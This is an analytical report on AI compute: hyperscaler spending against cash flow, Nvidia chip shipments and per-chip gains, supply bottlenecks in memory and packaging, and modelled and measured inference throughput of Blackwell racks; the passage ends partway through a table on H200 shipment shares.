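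The hyperscalers' capex grew 1.5-fold from 2022 to 2024, while Nvidia's Compute revenue grew ninefold. If the hyperscalers bought 60% of Nvidia's chips throughout, those chips rose from about 4% of their capex to 25%. The companies paid for much of the early surge by shifting capex toward chips. They could make that shift only once, and the share was about 23% in 2025, so chip spending now has to grow roughly in line with total capex.

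Forecasts of 2026 AI capex rose repeatedly. Wall Street's consensus went from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Vanguard's chart labels its $777 billion figure as actual spending, but part of it must be an estimate because the year was not over.

The money comes mainly from the companies' existing businesses, which are growing more slowly than the spending. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' quarterly filings from spring 2023 to early 2026. Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew about 23% a year, while cash capex grew 70%. On these trends, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moves the crossing by about a quarter in either direction, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by a quarter.

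On the same trends, Oracle had already passed that point by early 2026 and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web reports that Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% in a year, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

Companies can keep investing after their capex exceeds their operating cash flow, but they have to raise the difference elsewhere. If capex and operating cash flow were both $750 billion in 2026 and continued on their trends, capex would be about $1.28 trillion in 2027 and cash flow $920 billion, a gap of around $350 billion. In 2028 the gap would be more than $1 trillion.

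The gap in 2027 looks possible to finance. Alphabet alone recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports, and Amazon has sold bonds. According to FactSet (2026), the five companies are increasingly using debt, new shares and large leases. All five are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing.

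The gap in 2028 would be much harder to fill. Investment in computing infrastructure was already 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its share before the boom, and another two years of 70% growth would take it to nearly 4%. Epoch AI's extrapolation doesn't account for higher AI revenue, which could raise the companies' cash flow and delay the problem. But cash flow would have to almost double in 2027 and again in 2028 to cover spending on this trend.

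Analysts do not expect the trend to last. In Vanguard's chart, capex grows about 42% in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If chip spending follows that path and compute per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, new computing capacity would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027. From 2028 it would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, almost entirely because each dollar would buy more.

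## More chips or more powerful chips

Nvidia shipped about 4.0 million AI chips in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, and about 4.5 million in fiscal 2026. The total computing power it shipped per year rose 2.5-fold. Better hardware accounts for almost all of that growth if improvement is measured by computing power per chip, half if it is measured per dollar, and less than a third if it is measured per watt. These shares differ because Nvidia's new chips cost more, draw more power and contain more silicon than the ones they replaced.

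### Splitting shipments by the number of chips

Computing power shipped is the number of chips multiplied by the average H100e per chip. The table applies this to Nvidia's shipments in Epoch AI's sales database, grouped into fiscal years as in the dollar split. The chip count for November 2025 to January 2026 is inferred from estimated computing power, assuming the mix of chips stayed the same as in October.

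| Fiscal year | Chips | Growth | H100e per chip | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.82 million | | 0.37 | |
| 2024 | 1.47 million | 1.8-fold | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| 2025 | 4.0 million | 2.7-fold | 0.92 | 1.1-fold |
| 2026 | about 4.5 million | 1.1-fold | 2.07 | 2.2-fold |

Computing power per chip jumped when the H100 replaced the A100, hardly changed while Nvidia sold nearly three times as many chips, and jumped again with Blackwell. Over the three years, Nvidia's chip count grew 5.5-fold and the computing power of its average chip grew 5.7-fold, so each accounts for about half of the growth in total computing power. Measured in dollars, better hardware accounts for only 23% of the growth.

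Part of the last jump in power per chip came from the American export ban on the H20 rather than from better hardware. H20s fell from 26% of Nvidia's chips in fiscal 2025 to about 9% in fiscal 2026. Excluding H20s, the number of chips rose 1.4-fold and the power per chip 1.9-fold.

Other makers show the same pattern. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei together added 1.3 times as many chips in the first three quarters of 2025 as in the same months of 2024, and the average chip had 2.2 times the computing power. Google's average chip became 3.2 times as powerful when the TPU v6e replaced the v5e. AMD sold hardly more chips than the year before, but they were 1.3 times as powerful. The comparison leaves out Amazon because the database's quarterly rows still contain the old, inflated Trainium2 estimate.

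In the year to October 2026, Nvidia's growth again depended more on the number of chips it shipped. Its average chip was 1.7 H100e in the previous twelve months and could reach only about 2.5 with Blackwells alone, so power per chip rose at most 1.5-fold. Total computing power shipped rose roughly 2.1- to 2.2-fold, so Nvidia must have shipped about 1.45 times as many chips. Nearly every chip is now a Blackwell, so the average can't rise much further until Rubin makes up a large part of sales.

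### Why a count of chips flatters the hardware

The H100 and the B200 show where the different answers come from. The prices and power ratings are those in Epoch AI's database.

| | H100 | B200 | Increase | Gain in H100e per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1 H100e | 2.53 H100e | 2.53-fold | |
| Price | $25,000 | $37,000 | 1.48-fold | 1.71-fold per dollar |
| Rated power | 700 watts | 1,200 watts | 1.71-fold | 1.48-fold per watt |
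| Processor dies | 1 | 2 | 2-fold | 1.27-fold per die |

The B200 and its predecessor use closely related versions of one TSMC manufacturing process, and their dies are about the same size. Nvidia got most of the B200's extra speed by putting two dies in one package. A buyer concerned with how many chips fit in a rack can fairly call the B200 a better chip, but TSMC has to make about twice as much silicon for each one.

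For chips and dollars, the link is an identity:

H100e per chip = H100e per dollar × dollars per chip

Nvidia's Compute revenue per chip rose 1.4-fold, from about $25,500 in fiscal 2025 to $36,000 in fiscal 2026, while H100e per dollar rose 1.6-fold. Multiplying the two gives the 2.2-fold rise in power per chip. The higher price per chip counts as better hardware when growth is split into chip count and power per chip, but as extra spending when growth is split into dollars spent and power per dollar.

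The same calculation works for other units, such as dies or watts. If each Blackwell counts as two dies and every other chip as one, Nvidia's shipments grew from 4.4 million to 7.9 million dies. The total rated power of the chips shipped grew from 2.7 to 5.1 GW. The last column below gives the share of the logarithm of total growth that came from better hardware.

| Unit counted, fiscal 2025 to 2026 | Growth in units | Growth in H100e per unit | Share from better hardware |
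|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 87% |
| Dollars | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 50% |
| Dies | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 36% |
| Watts | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 31% |

The row for dies is close to the split in Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, which expected silicon production to grow 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. The gain in the row for watts is inflated because the H20 was also inefficient. Without H20s, it was only about 1.2-fold. The B300 lowers that figure because Nvidia rates it at 1,400 watts, 200 more than the B200, for the same 8-bit speed.

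Which row to use depends on the question. Someone planning power supplies needs the row for watts, and someone asking how much TSMC must produce needs the row for dies. The count of chips is the least useful of the four, because a designer can change it by putting more or fewer dies in each package.

### The largest AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025

Shipment data provide little information about the years before 2022. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 501 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of well-known AI models. They included only machines that were on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time.

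The researchers then kept the 389 machines they were confident about and fitted growth trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. They ranked machines by peak 16-bit operations per second.

| Measure | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5-fold | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.7 |
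| Power needed | 2.0-fold | 1.6–2.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | 1.8–2.1 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold | 1.25–1.43 |

More chips and more powerful chips again contributed about equally to the growth. Cost and power both roughly doubled each year, so performance per dollar and per watt each improved by only about a third a year.

The first leader in the data, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s in January 2019. It needed 13 megawatts (MW) and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. The last leader, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s by March 2025, needed about 300 MW and had cost an estimated $7 billion. Based on the chips' specifications, Colossus had about 57 times Summit's performance, with 8 times as much per chip, 2.5 times as much per watt and 1.6 times as much per dollar.

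Performance per chip in the largest machines has grown faster than the 16-bit speed of AI chips in general, which improved about 1.38-fold a year. The builders of the largest machines buy the best chips on the market. The data end in March 2025, when the largest machine still ran on Hopper chips, so they don't reflect Blackwell's effect on such machines.

The figures for power and cost are less certain than those for chips. When an owner had not published them, the researchers estimated them from the number and type of chips, and they expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. Errors of that size matter less for a six-year trend than for any one machine. The researchers attribute the gain in performance per watt almost entirely to new chips, because savings in cooling and power conversion came to less than 5% a year.

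### Record data centres since mid-2024

Epoch AI's data-centre dataset continues the story into 2026. It tracks the record for the largest single site, measured in two ways. The record for computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, Epoch AI found. The record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.9 to 2.7). Dividing one by the other gives the gain per watt:

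3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43-fold a year

The site with the most electrical power often has less computing power than a smaller site with more efficient chips. In October 2025 Microsoft's campus in Atlanta had about 370,000 H100e on 321 MW, while Amazon's site at New Carlisle had about 300,000 on 398 MW. New Carlisle uses Trainium2 chips, which give about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,150 in Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November 2026 with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Stargate's Abilene campus with 824 MW. At 750 H100e per megawatt, New Carlisle would have about 0.8 million H100e, compared with the 1.1 million that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2.

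The gap is wider for Chinese hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 150 MW in February 2026, or 16% of Colossus 2's power. In November Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing power at 7% of Colossus 2's.

The figure of 1.43 is based on chip and server specifications, not measured efficiency. At most sites Epoch AI infers the chips from the power, and where it knows the chips it calculates the power from them, so the figure reflects which chips the record sites contain. The first record holder was a Google site in Nebraska with about 340 H100e per megawatt, so the trend starts from a low base.

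The two growth rates are also uncertain. They are based on only ten record sizes for computing power and six for electrical power, and several of these are expansions of a site that already held the record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, growth in computing power ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year and growth in electrical power from 1.5- to 2.9-fold. The 1.43-fold gain in computing power per watt is plausible mainly because it is close to the 1.34-fold gain in the supercomputer study and the 1.48-fold gain from an H100 to a B200.

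The largest sites have grown faster than the industry's total shipments, so their growth is a poor measure of growth in the world's stock. Colossus 2 would hold less than 4% of the roughly 31 million H100e that makers had delivered by mid-2026. Epoch AI expects no site with much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The power records it projects for 2028, up to 2,263 MW at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, are about half what the trend would predict. Those dates depend on construction plans, which are delayed more often than moved up.

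### What limited the number of chips

Local shortages of power delay chips after delivery, but other shortages decide how many chips the makers can produce. A modern AI chip needs three scarce parts:

- Logic dies, the processors themselves, which TSMC makes on its most advanced production lines.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.
- Advanced packaging, mainly a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

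In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of each part, including dies and packaging, went into chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It multiplied the number of chips by the parts each one needs, added Nvidia's and AMD's growing inventories, and divided by world supply. Because makers use dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before, it counted supply from those earlier months.

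| Part | Basis for world supply | Supply for 2025's chips | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| Memory | Micron's estimates of market size | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Packaging | Reported monthly capacity at TSMC | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits, rather than logic. A chip designer that needed more logic could outbid phone makers for TSMC's wafers, while more packaging or memory required new production lines.

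Memory suppliers had sold out, which is stronger evidence of a shortage than the four largest designers' shares of supply. Those shares alone don't prove one, because few products other than AI chips use this memory or packaging. The four designers would therefore take most of the supply even if some of it went unsold. The memory share also rose partly because new American export controls shut Chinese buyers out of the market after December 2024.

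Growth in packaging capacity also helps explain why Nvidia's chip count rose so little. TSMC's packaging capacity went from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, so average capacity in 2025 was about twice the 2024 average. Nvidia shipped 1.8 times as many dies in fiscal 2026 as in the previous year, close to the growth in capacity, but most packages now contained two dies. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that chips differ so much in die size and memory that counting them doesn't show which part is scarce.

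Memory is an even tighter limit. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice the 141 of an H200, so a fixed supply of memory is enough for only about half as many B300s. Each B300 has 2.53 times the computing power of an H200, so total computing power rises by just 24%.

### Packaging and memory in 2026

The shortage has moved from packaging to memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the scarcest part in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. Their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. Memory became the limit during 2025, and the four designers used almost all of the supply in the second half of the year.

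In May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. In November, Nvidia forecast that higher memory prices would cut its profit margin, which suggests that supply was still short. Epoch AI's estimates of component use stop at the end of 2025, so the size of the shortage since then is unknown.

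Epoch AI saw packaging constraints easing, but Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on a press article, calls packaging the new bottleneck again. A Rubin package holds two large dies and eight memory stacks, as a B300 does, so it should take roughly as much packaging capacity while doing more arithmetic. Most of Rubin's gain has to come from TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. AI chips will then take a larger share of the most advanced logic wafers, which Epoch AI expects to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

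## From peak operations per second to tokens served

A rack of 72 GB200 chips can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at its peak. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs about 64 billion operations to process one token, so by division the rack could handle 11 million tokens a second. The best rate measured in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) works out to about 0.9 million tokens a second per rack, for a version of the model with the same basic design. Only about 100,000 of those were tokens of new text, and the rest were tokens in users' prompts.

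### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together. During decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the one before.

For each token, the model calculates sets of numbers called keys and values. In a step called attention, it uses them to take account of earlier text when it processes later tokens. The chips keep these numbers in fast memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. With Kimi K2.6, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 280 megabytes, and it grows with every token the model writes.

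Prefill uses a chip's arithmetic capacity well because the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once and applies them to thousands of tokens. In decoding, the chip has to read the parameters again for every new token, along with the user's whole cache. Reading all this takes far longer than the arithmetic for one token, so memory bandwidth limits decoding speed.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means serving many users in the same pass so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a short prompt on one chip with a model that uses all its parameters for every token:

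time per token = max(p × N ÷ M, 2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, M the memory bandwidth, b the number of users in the batch and C the chip's operations per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The formula takes the longer of the two times because a chip can read memory and calculate at the same time.

The two times are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × M). An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so with 8-bit parameters b is 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295 users. Serving one user would leave more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Beyond 295 users, adding more makes everyone wait longer without increasing the chip's total output.

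Kimi needs larger batches because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for any one token. Most of its layers each contain 384 blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through eight of them. Different users' tokens need different experts, so the share of experts that the chips must read grows with the batch. By Erdil's formula, it is 19% with 10 users and 88% with 100. For a large batch, the chips therefore have to read nearly all the trillion parameters, while each user adds only 32 billion parameters' worth of arithmetic.

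### Epoch AI's model of one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) builds on this approach to estimate how much text the world's Blackwell racks could produce. It assumes that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 sits in a 72-chip rack and runs Kimi K2.6, with 4-bit parameters and an 8-bit cache. In the main case, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back at no less than 35 tokens a second.

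| | GB200 racks | GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of racks | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, each | 720 quadrillion | 1,080 quadrillion |
| Fast memory, each | 13.4 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth, each | 576 terabytes a second | 576 terabytes a second |

For one GB200 rack that serves B users at once, Epoch AI calculates these times in milliseconds:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Memory |
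|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing the answers | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Most of the entries are easy to check. Reading 8,000 tokens takes 8,000 × 64 billion operations, or 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's peak, and attention adds roughly 0.3 milliseconds. A trillion 4-bit parameters fill 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.868 milliseconds. It must do so 1,000 times to write 1,000-token answers, so the answers take at least 868 milliseconds whether the rack serves one user or hundreds. Each user's cache adds about half a millisecond over the whole answer.

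Reading prompts leaves the memory almost idle, and writing answers leaves much of the arithmetic idle. Operators therefore overlap the two stages with a technique called chunked prefill, in which the chips work on the next users' prompts while they write the current answers. The time for a batch is then the larger of the two column totals:

time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

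The rack's output is 1,000 × B tokens divided by that time. With 100 users, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. The two totals are equal at about 870 users, where output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits output, so adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

The crossover at 870 users is approximate, because Epoch AI first derives 0.3 milliseconds per user for the arithmetic of writing, then uses 0.5 in the total. With 0.3, the crossover would be at about 1,090 users and the ceiling at 770,000 tokens a second.

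A second technique, speculative decoding, reduces the number of times the rack reads the parameters. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each correct prediction saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed at a given batch size but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up reading prompts.

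Speculative decoding lets a rack reach its arithmetic ceiling with fewer users, but can't raise that ceiling. If it cuts the memory time to a third, the crossover falls from 870 users to about 220, ignoring the arithmetic wasted on wrong guesses. Epoch AI puts the rack's output with both techniques at 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another.

### Calibrating the model on 111 measured runs

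Real racks don't reach these peak speeds. Epoch AI represents the losses with three numbers, which it estimated from 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs in SemiAnalysis' benchmark. For each run, the model predicted the wait for the first token and the time per token after that. The researchers then chose the values that made the median errors as small as possible:

- Arithmetic runs at 65% of its peak.
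- Memory bandwidth runs at 30% of its peak.
- Every decoding step takes an extra 5 milliseconds, whatever the batch size.

The 30% figure is lower than Epoch AI expected, partly because it also accounts for the data that GPUs send each other, which the model doesn't represent separately.

The fixed delay matches what SemiAnalysis sees at the fast end of its benchmark. In an August 2026 piece in *InferenceX Articles*, SemiAnalysis calculates that the memory bandwidth of an eight-GPU B200 server would allow 3,047 tokens a second for a single user of GLM-5, another Chinese open model. The best result from conventional serving software on any Nvidia system was 256 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the time GPUs take to start and synchronise the thousands of small programs that make up each step.

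In this model, a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 steps without speculative decoding, so the 5-millisecond delay at each step adds 5 seconds to a batch that otherwise takes 1.3 seconds. With 870 users, the three corrections together cut the rack's output from 667,000 tokens a second to about 93,000.

Serving more users recovers most of the loss, because they share the delay. Suppose speculative decoding cuts the number of steps to a third and the rack serves 10,000 users at once. The arithmetic takes 15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23 seconds, and the delay adds 1.7 seconds. The rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second, or 40 for each user, just above the minimum of 35. Epoch AI's calibrated estimate is also 400,000 tokens a second.

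### One fleet, three capacities

At 400,000 tokens a second each, the 27,000 GB200 racks could generate about 11 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI's total for both kinds of rack is 20 billion, which leaves 9 billion for the GB300 racks, or about 440,000 each. A gain of only 10% over the GB200 is plausible because the GB300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit arithmetic or at reading memory.

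The total depends heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output of all the racks, tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

These rates amount to between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth. Epoch AI based the shortest case on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The average query there has about 6,000 tokens and the average answer about 800. Coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

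The 40-fold range comes mostly from attention. Every token in a prompt has to be compared with the other tokens, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the rest of the arithmetic grows only in proportion. Scaling up the figures for 8,000 tokens gives the time a GB200 rack needs at peak speed to read one prompt:

| Prompt length | Parameters | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
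| 8,000 tokens | 0.7 ms | 0.3 ms | 1 ms |
| 25,000 tokens | 2.2 ms | 2.9 ms | 5 ms |
| 128,000 tokens | 11 ms | 77 ms | 88 ms |

This scaling slightly exaggerates the fall in output, partly because it leaves out the arithmetic needed to write the answer. But it shows that, in this model, long prompts reach the arithmetic limit with fewer users than short ones. Epoch AI finds that the crossover falls from about 870 users to 130 at 25,000 tokens.

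### Checking the totals

Epoch AI's calibrated model gives an output of 400,000 tokens a second per rack, much higher than anyone had measured. SemiAnalysis' best result for the GB200, without speculative decoding, was 12,587 tokens a second per GPU. That figure must include prompt tokens, because in the same tests 64 users of B200 chips received 29 tokens a second each, fewer than 1,900 in total, yet SemiAnalysis' table lists 4,021 for every GPU. The prompts were eight times as long as the answers, so a ninth of the 12,587 is output. That is about 1,400 tokens a second per GPU, or 100,000 per rack, a quarter of the model's figure.

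At the measured rate, the 48,000 racks would produce about 5 billion tokens a second, and perhaps 8 to 10 billion with speculative decoding. Epoch AI acknowledges that its uncalibrated model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest throughput, but the largest of those used far fewer chips than a full rack. Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 therefore extrapolates to a bigger system with more users than anyone had tested.

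The measured rates are also rising as the software improves. In April, a GB200 delivered 6,885 tokens a second at 49 tokens a second per user, and 2,173 at 78. In a later comparison, SemiAnalysis lists 8,980 at 64 tokens a second per user, well above both April figures. The 20 billion may be too high for the software of early 2026, but the same racks may reach it later.

Promising users more speed reduces the total, because it requires smaller batches. The same comparison shows how steep the trade-off is:

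| Speed for each user | GB200 output, prompt tokens included |
|---|---|
| 64 tokens a second | 8,980 per GPU |
| 103 tokens a second | 1,545 per GPU |
| 141 tokens a second | 733 per GPU |

Serving each user slightly more than twice as fast cuts the rack's output to a twelfth. Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens a second is near the low end of what companies offered in May 2026. In its spot checks, GPT-5.5 ran at 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60.

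The rack count is too high for the end of 2025 because Epoch AI counted racks sold rather than running. Its sales model estimates that about 2.3 million Blackwell chips had been delivered by September 2025 and 3.4 million by December. If installation takes three months, only about two-thirds of the fleet was in service at the end of the year, and the estimate of 20 billion falls to about 13 billion.

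On the other hand, the two chips represent only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing 20 billion by 0.4 would give 50 billion for the whole stock, but other chips would probably serve this model less well, partly because the H100 probably gains no speed from 4-bit numbers. The links between chips also matter, because the GPUs have to exchange data about 120 times for every step of Kimi K2.5. In a 72-chip rack, they do this over Nvidia's fast internal links, but B200s in eight-chip servers have to send some of the data over a network about 36 times slower. In SemiAnalysis' tests, the racks produced 3.1 times as much per GPU as the servers. Epoch AI's total assumes that all Blackwells are in racks, so it would also be lower if some were sold in eight-chip servers.

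### Cached prompts and larger models

The figure of 0.5 billion for long prompts is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the chips read all 128,000 tokens from scratch. But an agent resends the same growing conversation dozens or hundreds of times, and the operator can keep the KV cache from one turn to the next. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) is a benchmark that replays 393 coding sessions SemiAnalysis recorded from its own staff. In runs with one large model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and chips could reuse more than 95% of the input.

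If the cache covers 95% of a 128,000-token prompt, the arithmetic for reading the prompt falls from 88 milliseconds to about 4. Memory bandwidth then becomes the tighter limit, because the rack has to read the cache, about 4.5 gigabytes, again for every token it writes. For a 1,000-token answer, that takes about 8 milliseconds in total at peak bandwidth. By this rough calculation, the fleet could write several times more than 0.5 billion tokens a second.

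The operator also has to store all those caches. After the parameters are loaded, a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 of them at 4.5 gigabytes each. When Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agents on a B300 server, 91% of the input was already in the chips' fast memory. With 196 agents on a B200 server, whose chips have the same H100-equivalent rating, 73% was in fast memory and nearly 20% had to be fetched from slower memory.

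Outside coding, both requests and answers are shorter. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a full year of traffic from a platform that runs open models for its customers. The 6.12 billion requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens, an average of about 5,800 input and 410 output tokens per request. By Epoch AI's formulas, that mix would lower a rack's output by roughly a quarter compared with the 8,000-token case, before any cache reuse. On this platform, most requests had either almost all of their prompt in the cache or almost none of it.

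Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their models are, and a larger model would reduce every total. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, that many parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes and take nearly three times as long to read as Kimi K2.6's. The amount of arithmetic depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, about one and a half times as many as Kimi K2.6 uses.

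### Idle capacity

All of these totals assume that every rack always has a full batch of users, but demand varies by the hour. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower at night and on weekends. An operator that owns enough chips for the busiest hour has spare chips for the rest of the day.

Caching adds to the problem. A request takes the least computation on the machine that already holds its cache, but sending related requests to the same machine overloads some machines and leaves others idle. Nixon and colleagues found that operators have to trade cache reuse against an even load.

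*Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese internet company Tencent recovers idle GPU capacity. Tencent keeps spare GPUs for bursts of traffic, because users of live services won't tolerate delays. Its system fills the gaps with work that can wait, such as processing documents, and pauses that work within a millisecond when a user's request arrives. On 8,054 GPUs, it raised average utilisation by 34.6%, equivalent to saving 2,170 GPUs by the paper's estimate. So about 27% of the cluster's capacity had been going to waste, and probably more, since the system can't fill every gap.

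Other measurements cover memory use. *Harvest* (2026), a paper on lending spare GPU memory, cites averages of 43% in a large cloud provider's inference cluster and 42% at ByteDance. These figures suggest that many chips run smaller batches than their memory could hold. They don't show how busy the arithmetic units were, since those can be fully used while memory is not.

Even a direct measurement of how busy a chip is can overstate its useful work. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) describes an H100 that measured as 72% busy while serving 32 users of a small open model. The chip multiplies numbers in blocks with 64 rows, and 32 users fill only half of those rows, so about half of the apparent work was on empty rows. An operator's utilisation percentage is therefore closer to an upper limit on useful work than to a measure of it.

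The lowest utilisation figures come from companies outside the AI industry that have their own GPUs. 华尔街见闻's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) covers surveys by the American technology site VentureBeat of 385 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. From July to September 2026, 79% of them said that their GPUs were idle at least half the time. Many of these companies had bought GPUs during the shortage, but their staff preferred models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run on other companies' chips. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) gives an even higher idle share, but it is an opinion article.

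These surveys have little bearing on the world total, because the hyperscalers own most of the computing power. Large AI sites typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity, which suggests that they are much busier. However, that figure includes training, and a chip draws power whether or not its work is useful.

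## How fast inference capacity has grown and how much of the fleet serves it

The AI chips delivered by mid-2026 could serve 4.6 times as many agent requests as those delivered by mid-2025, but perform only 2.6 times as many peak 8-bit operations. Both figures come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and cover the same chipmakers and the same twelve months. Different inference jobs use arithmetic, memory and the links between chips in different proportions, so the growth rate depends on the job.

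All the published rates come from Epoch AI:

| What grew | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations of all chips delivered | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Peak operations, as a longer trend | to about the end of 2025 | 3.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth shipped | to about the end of 2025 | 4.1-fold (4.0–4.5) |
| Tokens per second for one fixed model | projected from the end of 2025 | 3.4-fold |
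| Agent requests served at once | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold (4.2–5.1) |

### Memory bandwidth

Total memory bandwidth shipped is a useful second measure of inference capacity. Epoch AI multiplies each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip and gets a total of about 70 million terabytes a second (TB/s), with a 90% interval of 68 to 75 million. This is consistent with the chip count, since it works out to 3.4 TB/s for each of the 20.5 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025, and an H100 has 3.35 TB/s.

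The awkward part is Nvidia's Hopper generation, because the sales database lists H100s and H200s together and the H200 reads its memory 43% faster. Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share of Hopper shipments followed a logistic curve, which starts near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off:

H200 share = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date of the crossover, k sets the speed of the change and L is the level at which the share settles. A program draws many random values for the crossover date, the speed and the final level, and gives more weight to the curves that best match six pieces of evidence:

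| Evidence | Value |
|---|---|
| H200 share, second quarter of 2024 | about 5% |
| H200 share, third quarter of 2024 | about 25% |
| H200 share, fourth quarter of 2024 | about 55% |
| H200 share, first quarter of 2025 | about 85% |
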